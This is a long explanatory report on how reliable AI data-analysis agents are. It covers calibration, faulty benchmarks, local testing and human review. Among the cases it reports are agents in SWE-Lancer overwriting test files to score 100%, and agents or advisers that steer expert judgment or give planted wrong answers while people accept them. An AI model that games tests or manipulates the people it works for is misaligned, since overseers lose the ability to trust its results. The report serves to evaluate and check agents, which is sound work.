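Five runs that share a misreading agree on every question, but if their mistakes are independent, all five agree on less than a tenth of the questions. An agent that always gives the same answer may therefore be very accurate or may be repeating its errors, and rerunning it can't show which.

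Real agents make both kinds of mistake. The Data Agent Benchmark's patent queries and Nesta's altered spreadsheets showed that shared mistakes are common enough to matter. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* that confidence estimates based on repeated samples can be too high when a model makes consistent mistakes.

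Using different models for the runs should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that the classical results on voting assume independent errors, while language models often share training data and fail in similar ways. Two models that learned to associate questionnaires with interview weights could agree on the wrong weight for the depression data.

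Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret than agreement. If two runs return 12% and 10.5% for the same precisely defined rate, at least one is wrong, and comparing their code will probably show where they diverged.

### Stated confidence

Users can also ask an agent how sure it is. Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. If an agent claims 90% confidence in all its answers and 70% are right, the error is 0.20.

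Giving a model web search seems to make its calibration worse. *Look It Up* (2025) compared models with and without search on a fixed set of questions:

| Model | Calibration error without search | Calibration error with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Search made the models more accurate overall, but it also raised their confidence, and their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. This is probably because the models treat finding a relevant page as evidence that they are right, even when the page doesn't settle the question. In analytical work, an agent might similarly find a variable called "weight" and stop looking.

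The type of tool may matter. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) contrasts search with running code, which gives definite feedback that can help ground a model's reasoning. Its pilot experiment used a very small model and tested search on factual questions and code on mathematics, so it is weak evidence about a current agent that analyses a survey. The benefit of running code would also be limited in survey analysis, because code that uses the wrong survey weight still runs without an error.

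On the Princeton team's general tasks, newer models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones, and Claude models did particularly well. The researchers measured this by asking each agent to review its completed work and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from flaws in the benchmark. Calibration improved when the researchers removed customer-service tasks with faulty answer keys or ambiguous instructions, because an agent that is right but marked wrong looks overconfident.

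An agent can be well calibrated without helping a reviewer decide which answers to check. For example, two agents might each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. The first gives 75% confidence for every answer. The second gives 95% for 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 45% for the other 40, of which 18 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second's scores are much use to a reviewer, who could find 22 of the 25 errors by checking the 40 low-confidence answers.

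This ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. A standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the Princeton team's tests, discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks. On research tasks, it had not noticeably improved in recent models and was worse in some of the newest. The research tasks are closer to document analysis, so an organisation shouldn't assume that a low-confidence flag will catch most errors.

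Confidence estimates that come from outside the agent may work better. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare each step of an agent's clinical diagnosis with written medical guidelines, then used cases with known answers to convert the ratings into probabilities. The discrimination score exceeded 0.94 on three diseases. Ratings made without the guidelines did not significantly separate correct from incorrect work in a preliminary test. The approach might carry over to survey analysis, which also has written rules, such as CDC's instructions on weights, but it would need a set of past analyses that had already been checked for correctness.

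### Declining to answer

Sometimes the only correct response is to say that the data can't answer the question. Suppose the health department asks for the depression rate among teenagers, but the public file has no depression scores for anyone under 18. An agent should explain this, but it could instead compute a rate for 18- and 19-year-olds and label it "teenagers".

LongDA and the Data Agent Benchmark can't show how often agents do this, because every question in them has a reference answer. The Princeton study measured agents' confidence after they had finished, which doesn't show whether they know when to stop, since an agent might give its teenage figure 40% confidence and still put it in a table.

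The closest evidence on whether agents signal their errors is how they fail on answerable questions. On LongDA, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 but left far more queries unanswered. The unanswered queries don't necessarily show that it could detect its limits, since it may have run out of steps or returned its answers in the wrong format.

Scoring rules may encourage agents to guess. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal, an agent can only gain by answering. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. An agent that is right with probability p then gains, on average,

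p − c(1 − p)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). When a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should decline unless it is more than 90% sure. A department dividing a clinic budget might well want such a rule, but the rule depends on the agent's 90% meaning 90%, and on its low confidence falling on the answers that are actually wrong.

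## What do benchmark scores say about an organisation's own questions?

Before a health department relies on an agent, it needs to know how often the agent is right on the department's own questions and data. A published score doesn't measure this directly, because it comes from other questions and usually from a different harness. The score also depends on whether the benchmark's reference answers are right and how strictly the scoring compares answers with them. Each of these factors can raise or lower the score, so the department can't correct for them by subtracting a few points.

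### Different questions and a different harness

Scores can vary a lot even within one company's data. In September 2026, ClickHouse, a database company, published the results of testing 28 models on 201 questions that its staff had asked its internal agent. Of these, 83 needed customer records spread over many linked tables. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points lower on these 83 questions than on the rest, and that its queries reached the right group of tables only 55% of the time. Most recent models did about equally well on both kinds. A score from tidy, ready-joined tables is therefore most likely to mislead an organisation that uses an older or smaller model on messier data.

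Models may also have memorised public questions. ClickHouse showed each model the first 60% of a question from Spider, a database benchmark that has been public since 2018, and asked it to complete the question. The highest-scoring model nearly reproduced the questions word for word, with a similarity of 0.89 out of 1. The average similarity on ClickHouse's own unpublished questions was 0.06.

The harness can affect a score as much as the questions do, as the 15-point spread between harnesses on DataSpace showed. *AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 603 office tasks, mostly with spreadsheets, and gave each model a prepared summary of the files. Without the summary, eight of the 11 did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 0.8 points, but a small Qwen model lost 10.4. An organisation whose software provides no such summary cannot adjust the published scores by a fixed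 amount, because the loss depends on the model.

### Faulty reference answers

A benchmark's answer key can contain many errors. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two widely used tests of whether a model can turn a question into a database query. They found errors in 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that had public reference queries (62.8%).

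An AI reviewer first examined each question by running its own queries on the database. It flagged 274 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, and the researchers confirmed that 228 of them were flawed. They then looked for similar mistakes elsewhere and added those from an earlier audit. The most common cause, found in nearly 58% of the flawed questions in both benchmarks, was that the annotators had misunderstood the data. One question was about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used a column that included kindergarten. Other reference queries calculated a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which gives an age one year too high for anyone who hasn't yet had their birthday that year.

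Jin and Zhu also counted ambiguous questions as errors, and a faulty query can return the right result by luck, so the rates don't mean that more than half of the reference answers are wrong. But they may have missed some errors, because they didn't recheck every question that the AI reviewer had passed.

To see how such errors affect scores, the researchers took 100 random questions from the larger BIRD development set, corrected the 48 that needed it and retested 16 agents. Twelve agents scored higher and four lower. The agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had closely matched the ranking on the full set, so the corrections probably caused most of the reshuffling. The researchers also reworded 19 of the questions to make them clearer, which may explain some of the higher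 scores.

A faulty key can even favour the less accurate agent. Let b be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, a the agent's accuracy on the other questions, and m the share of the wrong reference answers that it matches. Then

measured score = (1 − b) × a + b × m

Suppose 20% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, and two agents each answer 80% of the other questions correctly. The first agent is also right on 80% of the questions with wrong reference answers, and it never matches a wrong one. It scores 64%, although its true accuracy is 80%. The second agent makes the same mistake as the annotators on half of those questions. It scores higher, at 74%, although its true accuracy can't be higher than 74%. Something similar happened with SFT CodeS-15B, one of the four agents whose scores fell. On two questions, it had mistakenly counted duplicates, as the annotators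 had, and it lost credit when the reference answers were corrected.

The tasks can also be faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten agent benchmarks, most of them about programming or using websites and apps. In seven, an agent could pass a task without the skill the task was meant to test, or fail despite having it. Seven had scoring that could count a failure as a success or the reverse, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

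These faults also raised some scores and lowered others. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. An agent passes such a task if it leaves the booking records unchanged, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, ahead of one based on GPT-4o at 35%. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed, which made one agent's score on the browser tasks 28 points too low. The benchmarks' developers may have repaired some of these faults since 2025.

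### Lenient and strict scoring

The same answers can produce very different scores, depending on the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, with five attempts per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 81% of the questions right at least once, but only 41% right on all five attempts. Its average accuracy was 64%. The scoring rule also changes which model ranks first. GPT-5.5 had the highest average accuracy, at 66%, while Claude Opus 5 got the most questions right on all five attempts, at 54%.

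The margin of error a benchmark allows has a similar effect. LongDA allows an error of one point, which can be too large for a budget, while an exact-match rule can reject an answer that is close enough. The department could set its own tolerance by working out how large an error would change its clinic budget.

### Developers, vendors and independent evaluators

The people who report a score may also gain from it. A model's developer chooses which results to announce. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported near-perfect scores on several tests and claimed unmatched accuracy and judgment in demanding professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models from many developers, found more mixed results in September. On a set of tasks from 44 occupations, Astra's rating was about 45 Elo points below that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of this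 size means the older model's work would win about 56% of comparisons. But on a test of professional documents, Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A vendor that tests its own product, as Hasura and Databricks did, has a more direct interest in the result, and it often chooses the questions, the competing product and the settings. Its figures may be accurate, but customers should want an independent party to reproduce them.

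An independent evaluator has less reason to favour one product, but its answer key can still be faulty. Artificial Analysis publishes its harness and grading instructions but keeps its questions private to stop developers from training on them. Outsiders therefore can't audit its reference answers the way Jin and Zhu audited BIRD's.

### The ClickHouse and Hex tests

ClickHouse started with 501 questions from its agent's logs. It dropped 26 that weren't self-contained questions and another 232 that couldn't be answered from its rebuilt, anonymised copy of the company's data. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the remaining 243. If at least two agreed, their answer became the reference answer. ClickHouse also dropped the 39 questions on which all three disagreed, and three more after a legal review.

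Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two points behind at less than a quarter of the cost, and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 65.7%. But these figures measure agreement with the majority of three other models, because nobody checked the reference answers by hand. If two of the three misread a column in the same way, a candidate that reads it correctly gets no credit. Nearly half of the reference answers come from a two-to-one vote. Dropping the questions on which all three disagreed probably also made the test easier. Brown acknowledges that ClickHouse doesn't know how often the three models agreed on a wrong answer.

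ClickHouse sells a database that LLM agents can query, so it benefits from interest in them. But its test doesn't compare its database with a rival's, and the company has released the test harness so that others can run it on their own data. Its ranking of models is therefore less suspect than a vendor's ranking of its own product.

Hex, which sells data analysis software, tested agents inside its product. Hex's *Introducing DataBench* describes 100 tasks about a fictional office-supplies company with deliberately messy records, including five columns that could plausibly mean revenue. Many of the tasks are vague requests for advice, such as whether to approve a larger advertising budget. Models averaged 75% on the more direct questions and 66% on the open-ended ones. On ten tasks where the easy answer was plausible but wrong, they averaged 54%.

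In one of these traps, a user wants a list of customers to call about late payments, but two billing systems disagree about who is behind. The easy answer of calling everyone on whom the systems disagree is wrong because a separate ledger shows that most of them have paid, which only Claude Opus 5 detected.

Hex's staff wrote the tasks and the marking instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, marked each answer three times. Its marks agreed 96% of the time, which shows that the marking was consistent but not that it was correct. Hex also has a commercial reason to show that analysis is hard for agents, because it sells software meant to help them with it.

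To make that case, Hex contrasts its results with a score of about 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Spider 2.0. That comparison is unreliable because, if the reference queries were still as faulty as the audit found, a score that high would partly reflect agreement with mistakes. However, Spider's team updated the queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and Zhu audited, so the 90% may have been measured against more accurate queries.

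### Building a local test

Husain (2026) points out in *Evals for Data Agents* that a general benchmark measures something different from a test of one's own product. An organisation can build its own test from questions that its staff have already answered. It should draw them at random from old requests and keep the original wording, because people tend to remember the interesting questions and tidy up the phrasing. Even a random sample will over-represent easier questions if it includes only those with a settled answer.

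Two analysts should work out each answer separately and then resolve any differences. For AIDABench, experts typically took one to two hours to write and check a reference answer, so 90 questions would take about 90 to 180 hours. An AI reviewer can help find mistakes in the answer key. The one Jin and Zhu used on BIRD cost $0.44 per question and caught 138 of the 161 errors that earlier human experts had found, but about one in six of its flags was a false alarm.

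If the analysts recheck an answer in the key only when the agent's answer differs from it, their corrections can only raise the agent's score. They should also recheck a sample of the answers that match, since both may contain the same mistake.

The test should include questions that the data can't answer, such as the one about depression among teenagers. For an ambiguous question, the analysts could accept a request for clarification or an answer that states which meaning the agent chose. They need to check that the data really can't answer the questions meant to be impossible. Hex had to change five such tasks because Claude Fable 5 kept finding legitimate ways to solve them.

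The department should score the unanswerable questions separately, because an agent that refuses every question would get all the unanswerable ones right. It could also run one dummy agent that always refuses and another that lists every possible answer, to see whether the scoring has the faults that Zhu and colleagues found.

Staff should set aside part of the test while they adjust the agent's instructions. If they keep rewriting the instructions until the agent passes all 90 questions, the score no longer shows how it will do on the next one. They could use 30 questions for adjustments and save the other 60 for a final test. The agent also must not have access to the answers. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Similarly, if a health department reuses questions from its published reports, an agent that can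 search the web could look up the answers.

For each failure, the analysts should record the first stage at which the agent went wrong, such as interpreting the question or choosing the survey weight. If most failures come from choosing the wrong weight, clearer documentation may help more than a different model. In ClickHouse's records, a wrong plan was the most common failure, accounting for 53% to 82% of failures for every model that had a substantial number. Because one mistake can lead to another, Artificial Analysis labelled each failed attempt with every type of error in it, and found that in 57% of failures the agent had settled too early on a wrong interpretation.

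The department has to repeat the test on a saved copy of the same data whenever the model, harness or settings change. Hex found, for example, that Claude Opus 5 did worse at its two highest effort settings than at the one below them, partly because it reconsidered and rejected simple correct answers.

### How many questions are enough

A test is a sample of the questions that people might ask, so its score has a margin of error. For n unrelated questions and a score of p, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% interval as

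p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The best Genie configuration scored 60% on the 90 questions in Databricks' second benchmark. The standard error is about 5.2 percentage points and the margin is about 10, so its accuracy on other questions of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such intervals are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The problem is small for scores near 60% but serious near 100%. If an agent makes no mistakes, p is 1 and the formula gives a margin of zero, even on a test of only five questions.

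A better method for a faultless test starts from the chance of getting such a result. An agent with an error rate of e answers n unrelated questions without a mistake with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

| Questions | Margin on a score of 60% | Upper bound on the error rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|
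| 30 | ±18 points | 9.5% |
| 60 | ±12 points | 4.9% |
| 90 | ±10 points | 3.3% |
| 300 | ±6 points | 1.0% |

An agent must answer about 60 questions without a mistake to show that its error rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. If it makes one mistake, it needs 93 questions in total to show that the rate is below 5%. Even an agent with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of answering 60 questions without a mistake.

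Repeating the same questions removes some of the noise from an agent's average score, but it can't show how the agent would do on a question outside the test. Five faultless attempts at each of 60 questions give 300 correct answers, but they still cover only 60 questions. If the agent understands a codebook correctly on one attempt, it will probably do so on the others.

Comparing two agents takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. ClickHouse's top two models were about four questions apart out of 201, or two percentage points. If we treat their scores as separate samples, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points. But suppose their results differed on only 20 questions, with the leader right on 12 and the runner-up right on the other 8. Miller's method, which uses the difference on each question, would cut the margin to about 4 points. The two-point lead would still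 be too small to separate the models, so a buyer could reasonably choose the cheaper one.

### Related questions and weak categories

These calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. Questions about one survey may all depend on the same weight, as in LongDA's blocks of queries, so they count for less. With m questions from each source, the test is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated questions. Here ρ measures how alike the results are within a source, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. If the department takes ten questions from each of nine surveys and ρ is 0.2, its 90 questions are worth about 32, and the margin on a score of 60% grows from 10 points to 17.

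Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems built from templates, where only details such as names and numbers change. The score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. Qiu used one small model, and variations on a template are unusually alike. The effect was milder on programming tasks from the same software project, which are less alike. Forty tasks from two projects gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random.

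Sixty correct answers about one health survey show little about the agent's error rate on other surveys. The department would learn more by asking it a few questions about each of many surveys.

An average can also hide a category in which the agent usually fails. Suppose 80 of the department's 90 questions are about simple rates, and the agent gets 76 of them right. The other ten are about trends across a change in definitions, like the series that Nesta's agent failed on, and it gets two right. Its overall score is 87%, but it scores only 20% on trends. With only ten questions, the true rate for trends could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. If the clinic budget depends on a trend, the department should test the agent on more trend questions before trusting it with one.

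## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Even an agent that does well on a local test will sometimes be wrong, and organisations usually rely on a person to catch its errors. But in recent experiments, people, including experts, mostly accepted what an AI system told them, whether or not it was right. Review can still work, but it takes more than reading a finished answer and finding it reasonable.

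### An experiment with a coin flip

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analyze data with Claude Code. All had passed a test on the subject, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

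The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. The analysts could measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They also had to decide whether to compare changes over time or adjusted levels, whether to cover all members or only those enrolled, and whether to give larger farms more weight. Both options were defensible in each case, and each decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to take it across the board's threshold.

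For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case it could for that option. The analysts, who didn't know about the coin flip, chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice: 92% for the outcome measure, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison and 81% for the population.

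Without the coin flip, 86% agreement might only mean that the analysts and the agent had independently found the same good reasons. But a coin flip has no connection with what an analyst would have chosen alone. Suppose a share s of analysts prefer the harvest per hectare and ignore the agent. The agent favours that measure half the time, so the expected rate of agreement is

0.5 × s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 50%

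whatever s is. Agreement above 50% therefore has to come from the agent's influence or from chance, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap this large. With an agreement rate of m, and each option favoured equally often, the agent's support for an option raised the probability that an analyst chose it by

2m − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 72 percentage points

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

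The agent's effect on the final recommendation is less certain. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. In the main analysis of the recommendations, the p-value was 0.069, meaning that an effect at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the agent had no influence. But by the time analysts made their recommendations, the agent had already shaped the estimate they were comparing with the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the service from the coin flips alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation.

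A manager reading the analysts' explanations would have had trouble noticing any of this. When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The experiment doesn't show that the analysts overlooked mistakes, because neither option was wrong. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a sound argument isn't the same as giving up one's judgment. That is fair, but the board would be paying for an expert's view of which measure suited its farms, and a different coin flip would often have reversed that view. The researchers made the agent's preferences stronger than usual to measure their effect, so an ordinary agent may have less influence. They tested one task with one model, Claude Opus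 4.8.

The analysts also seem to have benefited from the agent. Mediafax reports serious errors of method in the work of three of the 50 analysts who used it and six of the 11 who chose not to. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused the difference.

### Planted errors

In *Thinking, Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 study, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania tested what people do when the AI is wrong. Participants answered reasoning questions, some on their own and others with ChatGPT in a window they could ignore. According to Winsome Marketing, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some questions and confidently give a tempting wrong answer to others. The first experiment had 359 participants.

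Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that participants consulted ChatGPT more than half the time. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when ChatGPT was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to AI also made participants more confident, even though its answers were wrong about half the time.

With these figures, an AI that is right with probability q improves accuracy on average if

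25q > 15(1 − q)

which means that q only has to exceed 37.5%. People can therefore do better with an AI's help and still be poor at catching its mistakes. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted 93% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Digital Today gives 73.2% for the wrong answers, perhaps because it counts different parts of the study.

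A reviewer who accepted answers at the first pair of rates would remove few errors. If a share e of an agent's answers is wrong, the share of accepted answers that is wrong is

0.80e / (0.80e + 0.93(1 − e))

About 24% of GPT-5's well-formed answers on LongDA were wrong. This reviewer would lower that share to 21%, while one who rejected 80% of the wrong answers would lower it to 6%. Survey analysis is very different from a reasoning puzzle, so these figures only illustrate how much the final error rate depends on the reviewer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

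Shaw and Nave also varied the conditions of their experiments. Shaw explained on Marketplace that one experiment gave participants 30 seconds per question, and another paid them for each correct answer and told them whether they had got it right. Digital Today reports that time pressure made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while payment and feedback together made them less likely to.

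The feedback may have helped more than the money. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments from July 2026, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say "I don't know". Deliberately wrong AI suggestions made them much less willing to do so. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones barely reduced the effect. Someone who checks a disease rate seldom gets immediate feedback, so paying reviewers for accuracy may achieve little.

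User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether an AI gives good advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants made choices such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the AI advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers shifted participants' preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of participants called them helpful. Staff surveyed about an agent could similarly rate it as helpful even if it is often wrong.

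### Review of code and research

A person who produces an analysis with an agent may understand it less well than someone who wrote the code by hand. Strategize Your Career's *Is AI making you a worse developer?* describes a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, in which 52 junior engineers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those who used Claude scored 50% on a test afterward, and those who worked by hand scored 67%. The gap was widest in debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. The engineers with Claude were only about two minutes faster, which could be due to chance. All of them were new to the library, so the gap may be smaller for an analyst who already knows the survey and the programming language.

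Review by independent experts also has gaps. In the study by Miao and colleagues, most of the experts found no major error in reports by agents with an assigned belief. Peer review of research by people has a similar problem. *The Economist* and Refine, a company that verifies research, took 100 random papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper, and a person then checked it for serious errors. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* reports that one paper in ten had at least one grave error, which the journals' reviewers had evidently missed or let through.

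That exercise is also an example of successful review, at least on those ten or so papers. An AI reviewer can read every table without getting tired, and a person can then judge whether a discrepancy matters. Jin and Zhu divided the work similarly when they audited the database benchmarks. But an AI reviewer may fail to identify what needs checking. In an experiment on economic theory papers, Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University concluded that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the human judgment needed to locate it.

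### The Deloitte report

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor with a book she had never written. He found up to 20 errors, including references to research that didn't exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

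The department published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but removing a false reference doesn't show that the claim it was cited for is correct.

Neither Deloitte nor the department had caught the invented references before publication, although these are among the easiest errors to find. Anyone with the report can look for a book in a library catalogue, and a single missing book is enough to raise suspicion about the rest. A reviewer doesn't have to check them all, either. If one reference in ten is invented, a random check of 20 will find at least one with a probability of

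1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

A reviewer can't look up the right denominator for a percentage in a catalogue. If the health department's agent scores blank depression questionnaires as zero, its report contains only the resulting 10.5%, which looks as reasonable as the true 12%. An outsider like Rudge could read the whole report without finding anything wrong. To find the mistake, a reviewer needs the data, the code and the rule for incomplete responses, and has to think to check how the code treats blanks.

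### What makes review effective

A reviewer who has already worked out a rough answer can compare it with the agent's. In the coin-flip experiment, analysts who had stated a view kept it in 40% of the cases where the agent disagreed, while analysts overall went against the agent in only 14% of their choices. This suggests that committing to a view first helps, but the analysts who spoke up may have held stronger views. The researchers propose, but have not yet tested, having agents ask for the expert's opinion before giving their own. A rough estimate also helps reviewers catch only large errors. A reviewer who expects a depression rate of 10% to 14% will question an answer of 35% but not one of 10.5%, even if it is wrong.

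To catch smaller errors, reviewers need the code and the sources. Zhang and Coston advise analysts to check which columns the code uses, which records it includes and how it weights them, because the code may estimate something other than what the explanation describes. Their evidence comes from the models' responses, and they haven't tested whether reviewers who follow the advice catch more errors. The coin-flip experiment is another reason to start with the code, since the agent uses the explanation to argue for its answer.

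The clearest experimental evidence is for the effect of time, and it comes from the 30-second limit in the Pennsylvania study, though a deadline of days may affect reviewers differently. Time for review is also becoming scarce. Inc. Russia reports Anthropic's estimate that even its non-technical employees would need half their working day to read everything their agents produce. The same article quotes a Drexel University professor who warns that people get used to checks that rarely change anything. A reviewer who checks one answer every working day, from an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, has a 36% chance of going 20 working days without seeing an error. An organisation could test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally giving them answers with known mistakes.

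The evidence on expertise is mixed. In Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code, people who knew the subject recovered from errors more easily, but the analysis did not randomly assign people to tasks. Nesta similarly found that agents can fail silently when the analyst doesn't know the problem well. But neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence in the coin-flip experiment, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), although its sample of fifty analysts was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Knowledge of the particular data may also matter more than general training in statistics. For example, someone who remembers that the council began counting households in 2020 will question a sudden fall in users that a better statistician might accept.

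None of these experiments tested whether reviewers need the authority to reject a result, so the argument that they do rests on reasoning. A reviewer who finds the wrong survey weight the evening before a budget meeting can do little if only the project manager can delay the report. Reviewers need the power to send an analysis back, and they need to receive it early enough for someone to redo it.

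## Which checks should precede a consequential decision?

A reviewer with the time and authority to reject an agent's answer still has to know what to check. It makes sense to check first that the agent answered the right question, then to go through the sources, the data, the code and the result, because rerunning the code is a waste of time if the agent answered the wrong question. In the earlier depression query, for example, a health department wants the share of US adults aged 20 and over with depression, by sex, to divide a clinic budget.

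### Before the run

Whoever needs the answer should first write down the exact quantity they need. The department could write "the percentage of US civilians aged 20 and over, living outside institutions, who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 between August 2021 and August 2023, separately for men and women". Anyone can then check the published 16.0% and 10.1% against this definition and see that both figures cover the wrong ages, because they include 12-year-olds.

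The department should also write down what would change its decision. For example, it might plan to split the budget equally unless the rate for women is at least 3 percentage points above the rate for men. The analyst then knows how precise the answer has to be, and the department will find it harder to move the threshold once the result is in. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guide to checking analysis, similarly recommends that the person who commissions the work sign a specification and, if possible, explain how different amounts of uncertainty would affect the decision.

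Good evidence supports this step. When Zhang and Coston stated the target in their request about child welfare, nearly every response contained suitable code. But a written target can't include what its author doesn't know, such as a change in reporting that everyone has forgotten.

### The sources

A reviewer should next confirm that the agent used the right edition of each source and that the source covers the people the decision affects. NHANES leaves out people in institutions such as prisons. CDC also didn't give the depression questionnaire to anyone who needed an interpreter or someone to answer for them. A department that serves many people who speak neither English nor Spanish should know this before it relies on the rate.

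Comparisons over time need extra care. Brody and Hughes report that depression among people aged 12 and over rose from 8.2% in 2013–2014 to 13.1% in 2021–2023. Between those dates, the survey switched from asking the questions in face-to-face interviews to letting participants answer them on a computer. Some people may admit more on a computer than to an interviewer, so part of the rise could come from the new method. Brody and Hughes mention the change but don't estimate its effect.

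A reviewer should then open the passage behind each key number and read the heading, the unit and the definition. This catches invented references, like those in the Deloitte report, and figures from the wrong column. It doesn't catch a superseded figure, because the passage is genuine and the correction is in a later document. The reviewer has to look for that document separately, which agents working on the Treasury Bulletin often failed to do.

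### The data

Counting rows is quick and catches many errors. The demographics file for 2021–2023 has 11,933 people and the depression file has 6,337, with one row per person in each. After the agent joins the files, it should have 6,337 rows. If it has 11,933, the join kept people who aren't in the depression file. If a join that keeps only matching rows returns more than 6,337, some people appear twice.

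After the agent drops the incomplete questionnaires, at most 5,498 rows should remain, because only that many people gave a usable answer to the question about losing interest in things. The age limit removes a few more. If a reviewer still finds more than 6,000 rows, the data include blank questionnaires, which the code may be counting as zeros.

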